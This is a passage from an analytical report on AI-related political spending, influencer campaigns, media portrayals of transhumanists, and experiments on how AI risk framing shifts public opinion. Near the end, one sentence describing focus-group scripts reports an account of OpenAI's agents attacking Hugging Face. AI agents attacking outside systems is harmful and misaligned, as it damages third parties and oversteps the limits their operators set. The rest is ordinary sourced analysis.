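The main political network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework to override stronger state laws. It runs several super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page based on official filings, shows that they raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on races in the 2026 elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife,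 Anna, gave $25 million between them. These four people supplied 93 percent of the money, so the network depends on a few donors at least as much as AI safety does.

Its opponent is Public First, which supports stronger regulation and gets much of its known money from Anthropic and its staff. The table compares the two. The first three rows come from the Leading the Future page and its companion, Citation Needed's *Public First*. The last row gives the networks' own announcements, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

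| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Share spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28% |
| Announced total, including nonprofits | Over $140 million (April) | Over $80 million (June) |

Both announced totals are much higher than the filings show, largely because each network includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, has said it holds $50 million in cash, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). Some of the remaining gap may be money that was pledged but not given. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

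Transfers between committees would also have distorted these totals if Citation Needed hadn't accounted for them. American Mission, the network's committee for Republicans, raised only $250,000 itself but spent $16.3 million, because the lead committee passes money to its affiliates. Counting these transfers as new donations would overstate the totals by roughly $32 million.

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on money in politics, gives a larger figure. Its *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. It counts both OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic as part of the industry, although they fund opposing networks. One report can therefore treat Anthropic's money as industry influence while another treats it as part of an anti-industry machine.

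The safety side has also spent more on elections than its image suggests. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had put $48 million into races by mid-October, more than Leading the Future spent in the whole campaign. The comparison is imperfect, because the $48 million covers many groups and Leading the Future isn't the only network on its side. One safety donor, Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi he started giving after seeing Leading the Future's fundraising, because he didn't want politicians to be afraid to speak about AI.

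### Paid posts

Build American AI pays to persuade the public directly. It launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and an agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Pixel Envy quotes CNBC's report on the campaign and Wired's report on the offers. The Wired reporter, Taylor Lorenz, learned of the offers because the agency had pitched the campaign to her.

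In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell describes a second, less visible campaign. He identifies more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Only three were cautious about AI.

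Dowdell found the posts by following their links, which led to articles through a tracking address that recorded which influencer had sent each reader. Many of the links also included the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't reveal the clients. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, but most had no disclosure. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns for more oversight of AI companies, so it also has a side in this debate.

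Safety groups also pay for videos. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defends such deals as a way to close a "massive awareness gap". Sponsoring an optimistic video is no worse, provided viewers know who paid.

### Three kinds of optimist

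The funders of AI optimism have different aims. AI companies want customers and regulations they find acceptable. Their lobbying and communications budgets are separate from the election spending, and they rarely publish what they spend on press staff. The Campaign Legal Center estimates that the American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025. If companies spent 1 percent of that on communications, they would spend about $410 million, almost eleven times what Leading the Future spent on races.

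Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz want light regulation for the whole industry, including start-ups they haven't funded yet. Andreessen and Horowitz don't depend on reporters to be heard, because their firm publishes its own essays and podcasts. The investor David Sacks, who in September dared the AI companies to slow down, co-hosts the popular podcast *All-In*.

Transhumanist groups have different priorities from the two election networks. Humanity+ promotes the ideas in the Transhumanist Declaration, and the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler co-founded in the 1980s, supports work on nanotechnology, longevity and AI. Neither is a main donor to the networks. Critics' funding totals and election records leave out what such groups spend on themselves, so they can't be used to measure transhumanist budgets. They do show that Leading the Future's millions are not transhumanist money,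 so reporters shouldn't treat its campaigns as representing people who want longer lives.

Some money moves between the supposedly opposed camps. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups warning about AI, paid for the Foresight Institute's $247,000 course. Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute half a billion dollars in 2021. Critics who list him as a funder of doom leave out that he also wants to speed up technologies that protect people.

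Wealthy people who hope to live longer can fund laboratories instead of advocates. Sam Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company trying to add ten healthy years to people's lives. His investment is more than twice what Leading the Future's super PACs raised.

### From money to access

Advocates can reach the public by spending money on things that reporters and officials find useful. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Future of Life Institute in 2016, it noted that the institute had just hired someone to select and write news about global catastrophic risks for its website. Reporters could then find ready-made stories there.

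The institute's $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists shows a longer route to influence. According to the Federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), the grant paid for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity and other dangers. The Federation reports that a project, apparently the same one, ended with a report and a gala at the International Spy Museum attended by more than 200 leaders from government, industry and elsewhere. This route doesn't require anyone to lie or give orders, because an official who has met the report's writers is more likely to call them later.

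Grants also help people start careers. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This produced trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Reporters now call some of them for comment, and their job titles don't show who paid for their training. Funding for technical research can therefore affect coverage even if none of it is spent on communications.

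The Bull Moose Project published a report with a memorable number and offered briefings to journalists, regulators and policymakers. The New York Post ran the figures the same week, but wrongly described the $611 million in political giving as the combined total for candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations.

### Spending and influence

The two networks' biggest contest was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost in June, although Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him.

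Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. This was the AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

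Success rates can make political spending look more powerful than it is, because a donor can achieve a high rate by backing safe candidates, without changing any results. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, reported winning about 92 percent of its races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

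But a network can influence politicians without winning elections. White argues that much of its power comes from lawmakers' fear of being its next target. Election results don't show when a politician keeps quiet about AI for that reason. Spending can also have effects the donor didn't want. Bores told Sledge that the money spent on his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The AI safety movement's greatest influence may have come from its ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt quotes this as a boast, but the movement can influence people and still have little control over what they do. One of Habryka's examples is Shane Legg, who credits Yudkowsky with inspiring him to work on AGI and later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide ban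 on the kind of AI that DeepMind is trying to build.

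## How are optimistic transhumanists portrayed?

In February 2011, TIME ran the cover line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". George Dvorsky, a science journalist and transhumanist, remembers that cover as the high point of a golden era for his movement. In an August 2022 essay for Gizmodo, he gave his impression, without a count, that the "piercing roar" of those years had become "barely discernible background noise". The studies that come closest to measuring how the media portray transhumanists cover Slovak magazines, a bestselling book, a documentary and 600 pictures, and only part of that material is about AI.

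### Slovak magazines

For *Human Enhancement and Transhuman Technologies in Slovak Media Discourses*, Petrjánošová (2015) collected about 300 articles from 2009 to 2013, using keywords that ranged from "genetic doping" and "human cloning" to "cyborg" and "transhumanism". Two-thirds of the articles appeared in weeklies and monthlies, which had more room to explain an unfamiliar subject. The tone was optimistic and often one-sided. Readers learned that someone might soon manufacture cyborgs, but they had to turn to science fiction to read about the risks. Petrjánošová found no article that was equally one-sided against the technology.

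Much of the optimism came from Ivan Klinec, the expert journalists cited most, whom a business magazine introduced as the "boss of Slovak futurologists". In 2010 he told Brejk, a men's monthly, that people would probably be able to download their brains onto a computer before 2030 and could become "practically immortal". He told the business magazine that transhuman technologies would help to eliminate ageing and give humanity a chance to overcome its new crises. The coverage was friendly to transhumanism but gave a poor account of it. Neither interview, in the parts Petrjánošová prints, mentions the dangers that the Transhumanist Declaration lists.

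The popular weekly Život gave the least accurate description, in an article about Dan Brown's thriller *Inferno*. It said the basis of "this new philosophy" was that humankind must sacrifice part of the population to survive, using genetic manipulation and bioterrorism, which is a villain's plan in the novel. The passage took up less than a tenth of the article, but Petrjánošová thinks it was shocking enough for readers to remember.

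She concludes that the Slovak press had an "appalling lack of any critical discussion" of the moral questions. This is hard to judge from her paper, which gives better evidence that few people spoke for transhumanism than that there was little debate about it. She left out a third group of themes, on ethics, religion and regulation, because it was so extensive that it needed a separate article. She also reports no figures for how often each theme appeared. One of the two experts who gave the longest interviews was the bioethicist Peter Sýkora, who led her research project, so the coverage she studied included her own project's leader.

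*TechEthos D3.3*, a larger and newer study by Bernstein, Porcari and colleagues, examined how media in 13 countries covered the related subjects of neurotechnology, climate engineering and digital extended reality in 2021 and 2022. We can learn little about how journalists see transhumanists from a story about a brain implant for a paralysed patient, even though transhumanists care a great deal about such implants.

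### A bestseller, a documentary and 600 cyborgs

In *Deconstructing the Transhumanist Narrative*, a master's thesis in Vienna, Cokyasar (2022) asked whether popular science media "buy into" transhumanism. Coders marked 286 passages in Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus* and 100 in Tonje Hessen Schei's AI documentary *iHuman*. They looked for four narratives: that humans are a kind of machine, that technology is superior to humans, that people have a duty to enhance themselves, and that technology will inevitably replace us.

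| | *Homo Deus* | *iHuman* |
|---|---|---|
| Passages coded | 286 | 100 |
| Passages with a transhumanist narrative | 223 (78%) | 50 (50%) |
| Narratives the work supported | Over 80% | Nearly 97% |
| Passages on a duty to enhance humans | 40 | 0 |
| Overall tone | Mostly neutral | Neutral to pessimistic |

Cokyasar's transhumanist narratives include the predictions that AI will reach human-like abilities and that it will replace the human species. A work "supported" a narrative if it treated the idea as true, whether or not it welcomed the idea, so the second and third rows do not necessarily show two works promoting transhumanism. Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligence would kill everyone would probably count as support under these rules. In *iHuman*, 34 of the 50 passages were about inevitability, and enhancement, which is what transhumanists campaign for, never came up.

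The thesis ends with the question of why a respected broadcaster would show a "fear-mongering documentary littered with transhumanist narratives". Hopeful transhumanists would be surprised to be blamed for a frightening film. The reliability check was also weak, because the coders discussed their differences until they agreed at least 80 percent of the time, and the measure they used doesn't correct for chance. The thesis does show that two popular works spread the expectation of very powerful AI without much of the hope that transhumanists attach to it.

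Pictures can have a similar effect. For her Auckland doctoral thesis, *Transhumanist Visuality*, Frommherz (2016) coded 600 public images, including stock pictures, album covers and Photoshop contest entries. She gathered them between 2008 and 2014, partly by searching for words such as "cyborg" and "posthuman". In her reading, the images show "an obsession with the self rather than practical visions of the future" and offer no world for the enhanced person to live in.

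That is a fair criticism of many cyborg pictures, but a weaker one of transhumanists. Frommherz chose the images for convenience and then interpreted only the themes that favoured transhumanist ideas, knowingly or not. She noted fearful and critical images but did not pursue them. She also reports that Max More and Natasha Vita-More reject the cyborg as a symbol of their movement. More wrote in 2011 that transhumanists generally find the concept "primitive and unhelpful", since they would be just as happy with a drug or a genetic treatment. Vita-More has also called the cyborg an aesthetic predecessor of the posthuman, so she does not reject it entirely. In *Transhumanism*, Farman (2022) places the movement's core argument in its view of the mind, which is much harder to show in a picture than a metal arm. Illustrating an article on ageing research with a chrome face gives readers the wrong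 idea even if the article is accurate.

In *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, Hoyle (2024) argues that transhumanists present their future as beyond gender and race while repeatedly imagining white, able-bodied men. She interprets public figures, talks and fiction such as the television series *Years and Years*, and analyses Ray Kurzweil as a "tech futurist hero". Her thesis is a serious criticism of how some transhumanists picture the future, but it does not measure how journalists portray them.

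### Does transhumanism have a frame of its own?

The largest relevant study is about AI in general. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts. They also interviewed 44 AI professionals, whom Anthis found through AI events on LinkedIn. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times.

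To find topics, the software turned each word into a long list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. Words used in similar ways end up close together, and each cluster of such words is a topic. The researchers then gave the topics names. These are some of the ones they published:

| Topic | Source | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
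| X-risk Campaigns | News | campaign to stop, doomsday, autonomous weapons |
| Acceleration | News | accelerated, brave new, accelerates, postpandemic |
| Cancer | Twitter | cancer, pediatric, epilepsy, lung |
| Companionship | Twitter | older people, elderly, loved ones |

No published topic is about transhumanism, longer lives or ageing research. "Utopia" and "singularity", two words that readers might connect with transhumanist hopes, fall inside the topic on existential risk. The method can't show that the public treats hope for a better future as a threat. Such models often place opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", close together because they fit the same sentences, and people write both that AI will bring utopia and that it will wipe us out.

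The lack of a topic on transhumanism is also weak evidence that the news didn't cover it. Anthis and colleagues published only a selection of their topics, and their search terms covered AI and related technology but not longevity or human enhancement. To keep the newspaper model on the subject, they analysed only the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words per article. A long feature on ageing that mentioned AI once would have contributed only a few lines.

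The interviews give a better idea of where transhumanist aims might go. Anthis and colleagues found three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. People who favoured caution talked about bias, pollution, slow regulators and the power of large companies. An Indian data scientist compared AI companies to the colonial merchants who bought India's cotton cheaply, processed it in Britain and sold it back.

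Many of those who favoured speed said little about its purpose. Some thought ethics was already settled or somebody else's job. Others described AI as a remedy for human failings. One hoped it would pull humanity out of its "current downward spiral", and another thought the most ethical thing to do was to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence". The second remark is closer to effective accelerationism than to More's views, because it doesn't mention the survival of anyone now alive. Nobody in the interview passages the paper quotes gives longer or healthier lives as a reason to hurry.

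When the professionals did discuss morality, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, but not both. The Transhumanist Declaration stresses both, so it fits poorly into this pattern. Placing people on a single scale by how fast they want AI to develop also hides their reasons. More and Andreessen are both at the fast end, though More mainly wants people to stop dying and Andreessen mainly wants growth. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases, but his call for a slower pace puts him on the same side as people who expect mostly lost jobs. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause has no obvious place on the scale.

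So transhumanist aims can easily get lost when a position is reduced to "speed up", although the study wasn't designed to test this. Anthis and colleagues describe a similar loss on the other side, when someone argues that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, but investors hear only that it is coming. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In the same way, "AI could end ageing if we make it safe" can be shortened to "AI could end ageing" and then to "faster".

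### Portraits and stated views

A few articles illustrate how portraits of optimistic transhumanists compare with what those people believe. The articles were chosen for contrast, so they can't show how common each kind of portrait is, and several predate the current AI boom. Five questions help compare them. Does the person get to speak? Do readers learn that the aim is longer and healthier lives? Does the writer claim that the person denies AI's risks? Does the article lump the person in with company executives? Does the story lead with money or oddity?

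Mind Matters (2022), a website of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design, quoted Dvorsky's Gizmodo essay, but mostly about his private life. It quoted his account of losing his religious faith after the attacks of September 2001, moved on to the end of his marriage, and commented that "Dvorsky's god appears to be failing". His essay concludes that his original goals "remain worthwhile". The article didn't accuse him of denying risk, and mentioned that in 2020 he wanted people to upload their minds partly to escape existential dangers.

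The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality*, a review of a book by Mark O'Connell, treats two other transhumanists differently. It introduces Aubrey de Grey through his aim, as a scientist who "sees death as a disease to be cured", and Anders Sandberg as a neuroscientist who literally wishes to become an "emotional machine" and makes digital art that looks like early science-fiction fan art. Both details about Sandberg may be true, but they give no hint that he worked for years at an Oxford institute on threats to humanity's survival.

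TIME's September 2023 profile of Bryan Johnson, "The Man Who Thinks He Can Live Forever", gave more prominence to wealth and oddity. Johnson made his fortune by selling a payments company and was taking 111 pills a day. He spoke for himself, and his wish to live longer was clear. But he was spending around $2 million a year on his own body, so he poorly represents people who want treatments for everybody. The Observer's June 2024 interview with Kurzweil mostly let him explain his ideas. When the paper asked about existential risk, he pointed to the chapter on dangers in his new book. The paper also made clear that he was speaking as an author and not for Google, where he worked, which is a simple way to keep a thinker's views separate from his employer's.

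Articles by transhumanists have the opposite bias. Prisco's account of the January 2026 debate gave More and Vita-More plenty of space, though it included their disagreement with Yudkowsky. Transhumanists also sometimes link their movement to Elon Musk themselves. Dvorsky cites Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, as evidence that the transhumanist vision has started to make sense to many people, so a reporter who then treats Musk as a transhumanist is following Dvorsky's lead.

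In these examples, omissions are a bigger problem than misstated beliefs, which are rare. The writers especially leave out transhumanists' worries about risk, which exist alongside their hopes. An article can quote a transhumanist accurately on immortality and describe their house and pills without mentioning that the movement's own declaration calls for heavy spending on preventing catastrophe.

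### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think journalists are too kind to transhumanists because they ignore where transhumanist ideas came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the seven belief systems in the acronym belong together: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

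In an interview with Mindplex, Torres describes criticising transhumanism in the mid-2000s and then joining it. The technologies seemed inevitable to Torres, so helping to steer them seemed better than trying to stop them.

Gebru and Torres start their case with eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist and later president of the British Eugenics Society. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Later enthusiasts hoped to do it by altering genes or merging people with machines, but Gebru and Torres think they kept the belief that some kinds of human are better than others, with intelligence as the main yardstick. Bostrom's writing has given them material for this argument. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people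 might have more children, though he added that IQ scores had been rising. In January 2023, he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s.

Gebru and Torres then trace how the same people appear on the Extropians list, in the institutes that study existential risk, in the rationalist community and among the founders and funders of AI companies. They argue that this history matters today because the bundle of ideologies supplied the goal of building AGI. In their account, promises of utopia make that goal look worth almost any sacrifice, and warnings of extinction make the people building AGI look like the most important people on Earth. Meanwhile, others are harmed, such as badly paid data workers and artists whose work the companies take.

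They also object, on engineering grounds, that a machine meant to do everything can't be tested the way the maker of an X-ray-reading program has to test it, because it has no definite task to fail at. They would prefer developers to build systems with a clear purpose. If they are right, a reporter who presents a dispute between an AI optimist and an AI "doomer" as the whole debate has covered only a disagreement within one small group.

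The historical part of this is largely correct, and Sandberg, a leading transhumanist, tells much the same story with pride. He told Gizmodo that the movement mattered mainly as a set of "intellectual salons". He credited it with Bostrom's work on existential risk, Yudkowsky's part in forming the AI safety community, and some of the groundwork for cryptocurrency.

The main objection to the label is that it groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence and More opposes even a moratorium, so knowing that both belong to the "bundle" doesn't help predict what either would do about AI. Many effective altruists spend their money on fighting malaria and helping farm animals. In 2023, when Torres was already using the acronym, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and overlooks the left-wing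 side of futurism. Hughes describes his own politics as an attempt at "a social democratic vision of an enhanced future". He also lists Mormon, libertarian and other branches of transhumanism, which disagree about nearly everything except the freedom to change oneself.

Gebru and Torres give transhumanism's eugenic origins too much weight. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, were committed eugenicists, but nobody rejects McCombs and Shaw's study of voters for using that coefficient. Coercion was the worst part of eugenics, and transhumanists say they want people to choose for themselves. The history is relevant if someone still holds the old ideal, for example by treating clever people's lives as worth more. Critics should then quote that person, because sharing a mailing list thirty years ago doesn't prove that someone holds this ideal.

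Defenders tend to respond to the label "TESCREAL" and skip the critics' strongest point, which is that people who disagree about how fast to build AGI can still share the assumption that AGI is the thing to argue about. The acronym is a useful reminder for reporters to look for ties between sources, but it is a bad way to describe any one source. Readers can check that Bostrom helped write the Transhumanist Declaration, whereas calling him "a TESCREAList" also passes judgment on six other movements.

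### Are the optimists ignored?

Most counts find more favourable than unfavourable news coverage of AI, but the word "transhumanism" and the people who use it seem to have faded from the news. Much of the discussion of that fading comes from one article. BioEdge's *Whatever happened to transhumanism?* (2022), a newsletter item, repeats Sandberg's comments from Dvorsky's essay. Sandberg made them in 2022, months before ChatGPT, so they can't describe anything that has happened since, though the item's web page carries a date in October 2025 that could make them look recent.

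He said this was because much of the technology had become ordinary. People wear computers, take RNA vaccines and get help from AI, so "we are living in a partially transhuman world". But he said the philosophy of choosing to "deliberately embrace the change" had not become mainstream. Vita-More agreed that people now discuss cryonics or mind uploading without mentioning transhumanism, which she regretted a little.

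Dvorsky's interviewees, several transhumanists and one prominent critic, also gave other explanations. Sandberg blamed wars, the financial crisis and climate change for a more pessimistic mood, and admitted that "nothing gets older faster than future visions". The critic, Nigel Cameron, thought that naive talk about the future became less interesting once people faced real problems such as privacy and gene editing. PJ Manney, a novelist sympathetic to the movement, was harsher, saying that its lack of thought about consequences and its "narcissistic demands" had always been its downfall. None of them blamed hostile journalists for the silence, though the transhumanists among them had an obvious reason to.

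Low public interest is a plausible cause. Dvorsky thinks the wider public is detached, and the Guardian's hopeful AI feature drew far fewer readers than its frightening one. But a magazine has put immortality on its cover, presumably because its editors expected readers to care, and Johnson has easily attracted attention. Readers may be more interested in long life than in the philosophy behind it.

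There is better evidence for a shortage of spokespeople. One futurologist dominated coverage in Slovakia. By 2022 the Toronto association Dvorsky had helped found and the online magazine he had helped edit were both defunct, and he had moved on to writing about spaceflight. Gizmodo had lost a writer who regularly covered transhumanism, which could have happened even if no editor disliked the subject. Hughes thinks the time for a single transhumanist movement has passed and expects smaller groups focused on longevity, AI or brain implants. Reporters would then have trouble choosing someone to speak for transhumanism.

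Technology companies have also adopted many transhumanist ideas. Musk talks about brain implants, Altman funds research on extending healthy life, and Amodei writes about curing disease, so reporters can present the optimistic view without interviewing a transhumanist.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting articles that use the word "transhumanism" separately from articles about related ideas, such as anti-ageing drugs and brain implants. If the first count fell over time while the second rose, that would point to absorption. If both fell, low interest would be more likely. To test for dislike, researchers could offer editors the same opinion article from two equally qualified writers, one described as a longevity researcher and the other as a transhumanist, and compare how often each is accepted.

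So far, the evidence best supports absorption and the lack of spokespeople as explanations, while hostility is possible but untested. Absorption can harm the optimists, because readers who hear an executive promise longer lives may never learn that many of the people who first made that promise also warned about the risks.

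## Does the framing change what people think?

Headlines about catastrophe make people a little more likely to believe that AI could cause one, but they don't seem to reduce concern about the harms AI causes today. The best evidence comes from three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

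### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening lines about existential risk, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

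In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question combined how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

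| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
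| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point while everyone else stays the same. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all of them were wrong, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After this adjustment, only the 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 in the table remain significant. The 0.18 is the opposite of a distraction effect, since reading about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms.

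The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result supporting the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study found no fall, though it was larger and its participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome instead of one chosen at random. Estimates worked back from the published p-values suggest that a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales would be hard to reconcile with its results. This is reasonably good evidence that five such headlines cause little or no distraction.

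Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Participants thought the immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. As the LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, people may be less concerned about extinction only because they consider it less likely.

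The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of hopeful coverage. The article charts the benefit group's ratings but doesn't estimate the effect of the benefit headlines. It does report that participants thought AI was more capable of producing benefits than of causing existential harm.

Reading five headlines is also different from following the news for a year. By February 2024 even the control group had lived through the open letters and magazine covers of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a few more headlines to that coverage. Participants answered soon after reading, and the main results concern their opinions, not their behaviour. Hoes and Gilardi did measure whether some participants would sign a petition, but the article's main text doesn't report the result.

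The experiments also did not test how editors' omissions affect readers. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same article about an AI-designed drug, but including a passage on longer lives in only one group's version.

Longer exposure may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public.

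### Distraction in politics

Warnings of extinction could still distract governments and foundations, even if they don't distract readers. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a minister has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question how distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation.

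The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom the LessWrong essay quotes, used to believe the distraction argument and now says he was wrong. He doesn't think the political version of it has held up either. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate. The essay's author disagrees and thinks the ethics campaigners have made it harder for people worried about extinction to be heard. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also bear on whether warnings about present harms reduce concern about extinction, since one group read only about immediate harms. The article charts that group's ratings but doesn't estimate the effect.

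*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a common version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and the investment distracts from present harms. The paper notes that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It finds the argument stronger when technology executives oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves. But that problem comes from what the executives want, and would remain even if they never mentioned extinction.

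### Hopeful messages and who delivers them

No published experiment appears to have properly tested a transhumanist message about AI. The closest rigorous study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), is about AI's effect on the environment. Its 2,142 American participants read a hopeful text on how AI can save energy, a negative one on how much electricity it uses, or neither, and then rated that effect from −100 to 100. Those who read neither gave an average rating of 8.5. The hopeful text raised ratings by about 21 points, and the negative one lowered them by about 29.

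The negative text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the hopeful one had no clear effect on views beyond the environment. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that the hopeful text was mostly about energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. A less simple explanation is that bad news about one subject may more easily affect people's views of others. The hopeful text did increase people's interest in buying AI thermostats and their support for subsidies for AI heating and cooling.

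These effects are much larger than those of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, probably because many people had no firm opinion about AI and energy. Participants also learned facts from the texts, so the experiment tested information as well as framing. It made almost no difference whether the texts named a scientist or a journalist as the source.

An executive may be less persuasive than either, at least to some audiences. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which people continuously registered their reactions to a script. The first version cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced their warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many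 were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health and longevity. This is the nearest thing to a test of transhumanist hopes, but it wasn't a fair one, because the research aimed to find a persuasive case for regulation and used the optimistic script as the opposing case. The study's own summary says the script contained many weak arguments. An optimist would have written a different one, perhaps about a single disease and a drug already in trials. The groups were also too small and unrepresentative to show what most Americans think.

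In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The team wants stronger AI regulation and was looking for effective messages, so it had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

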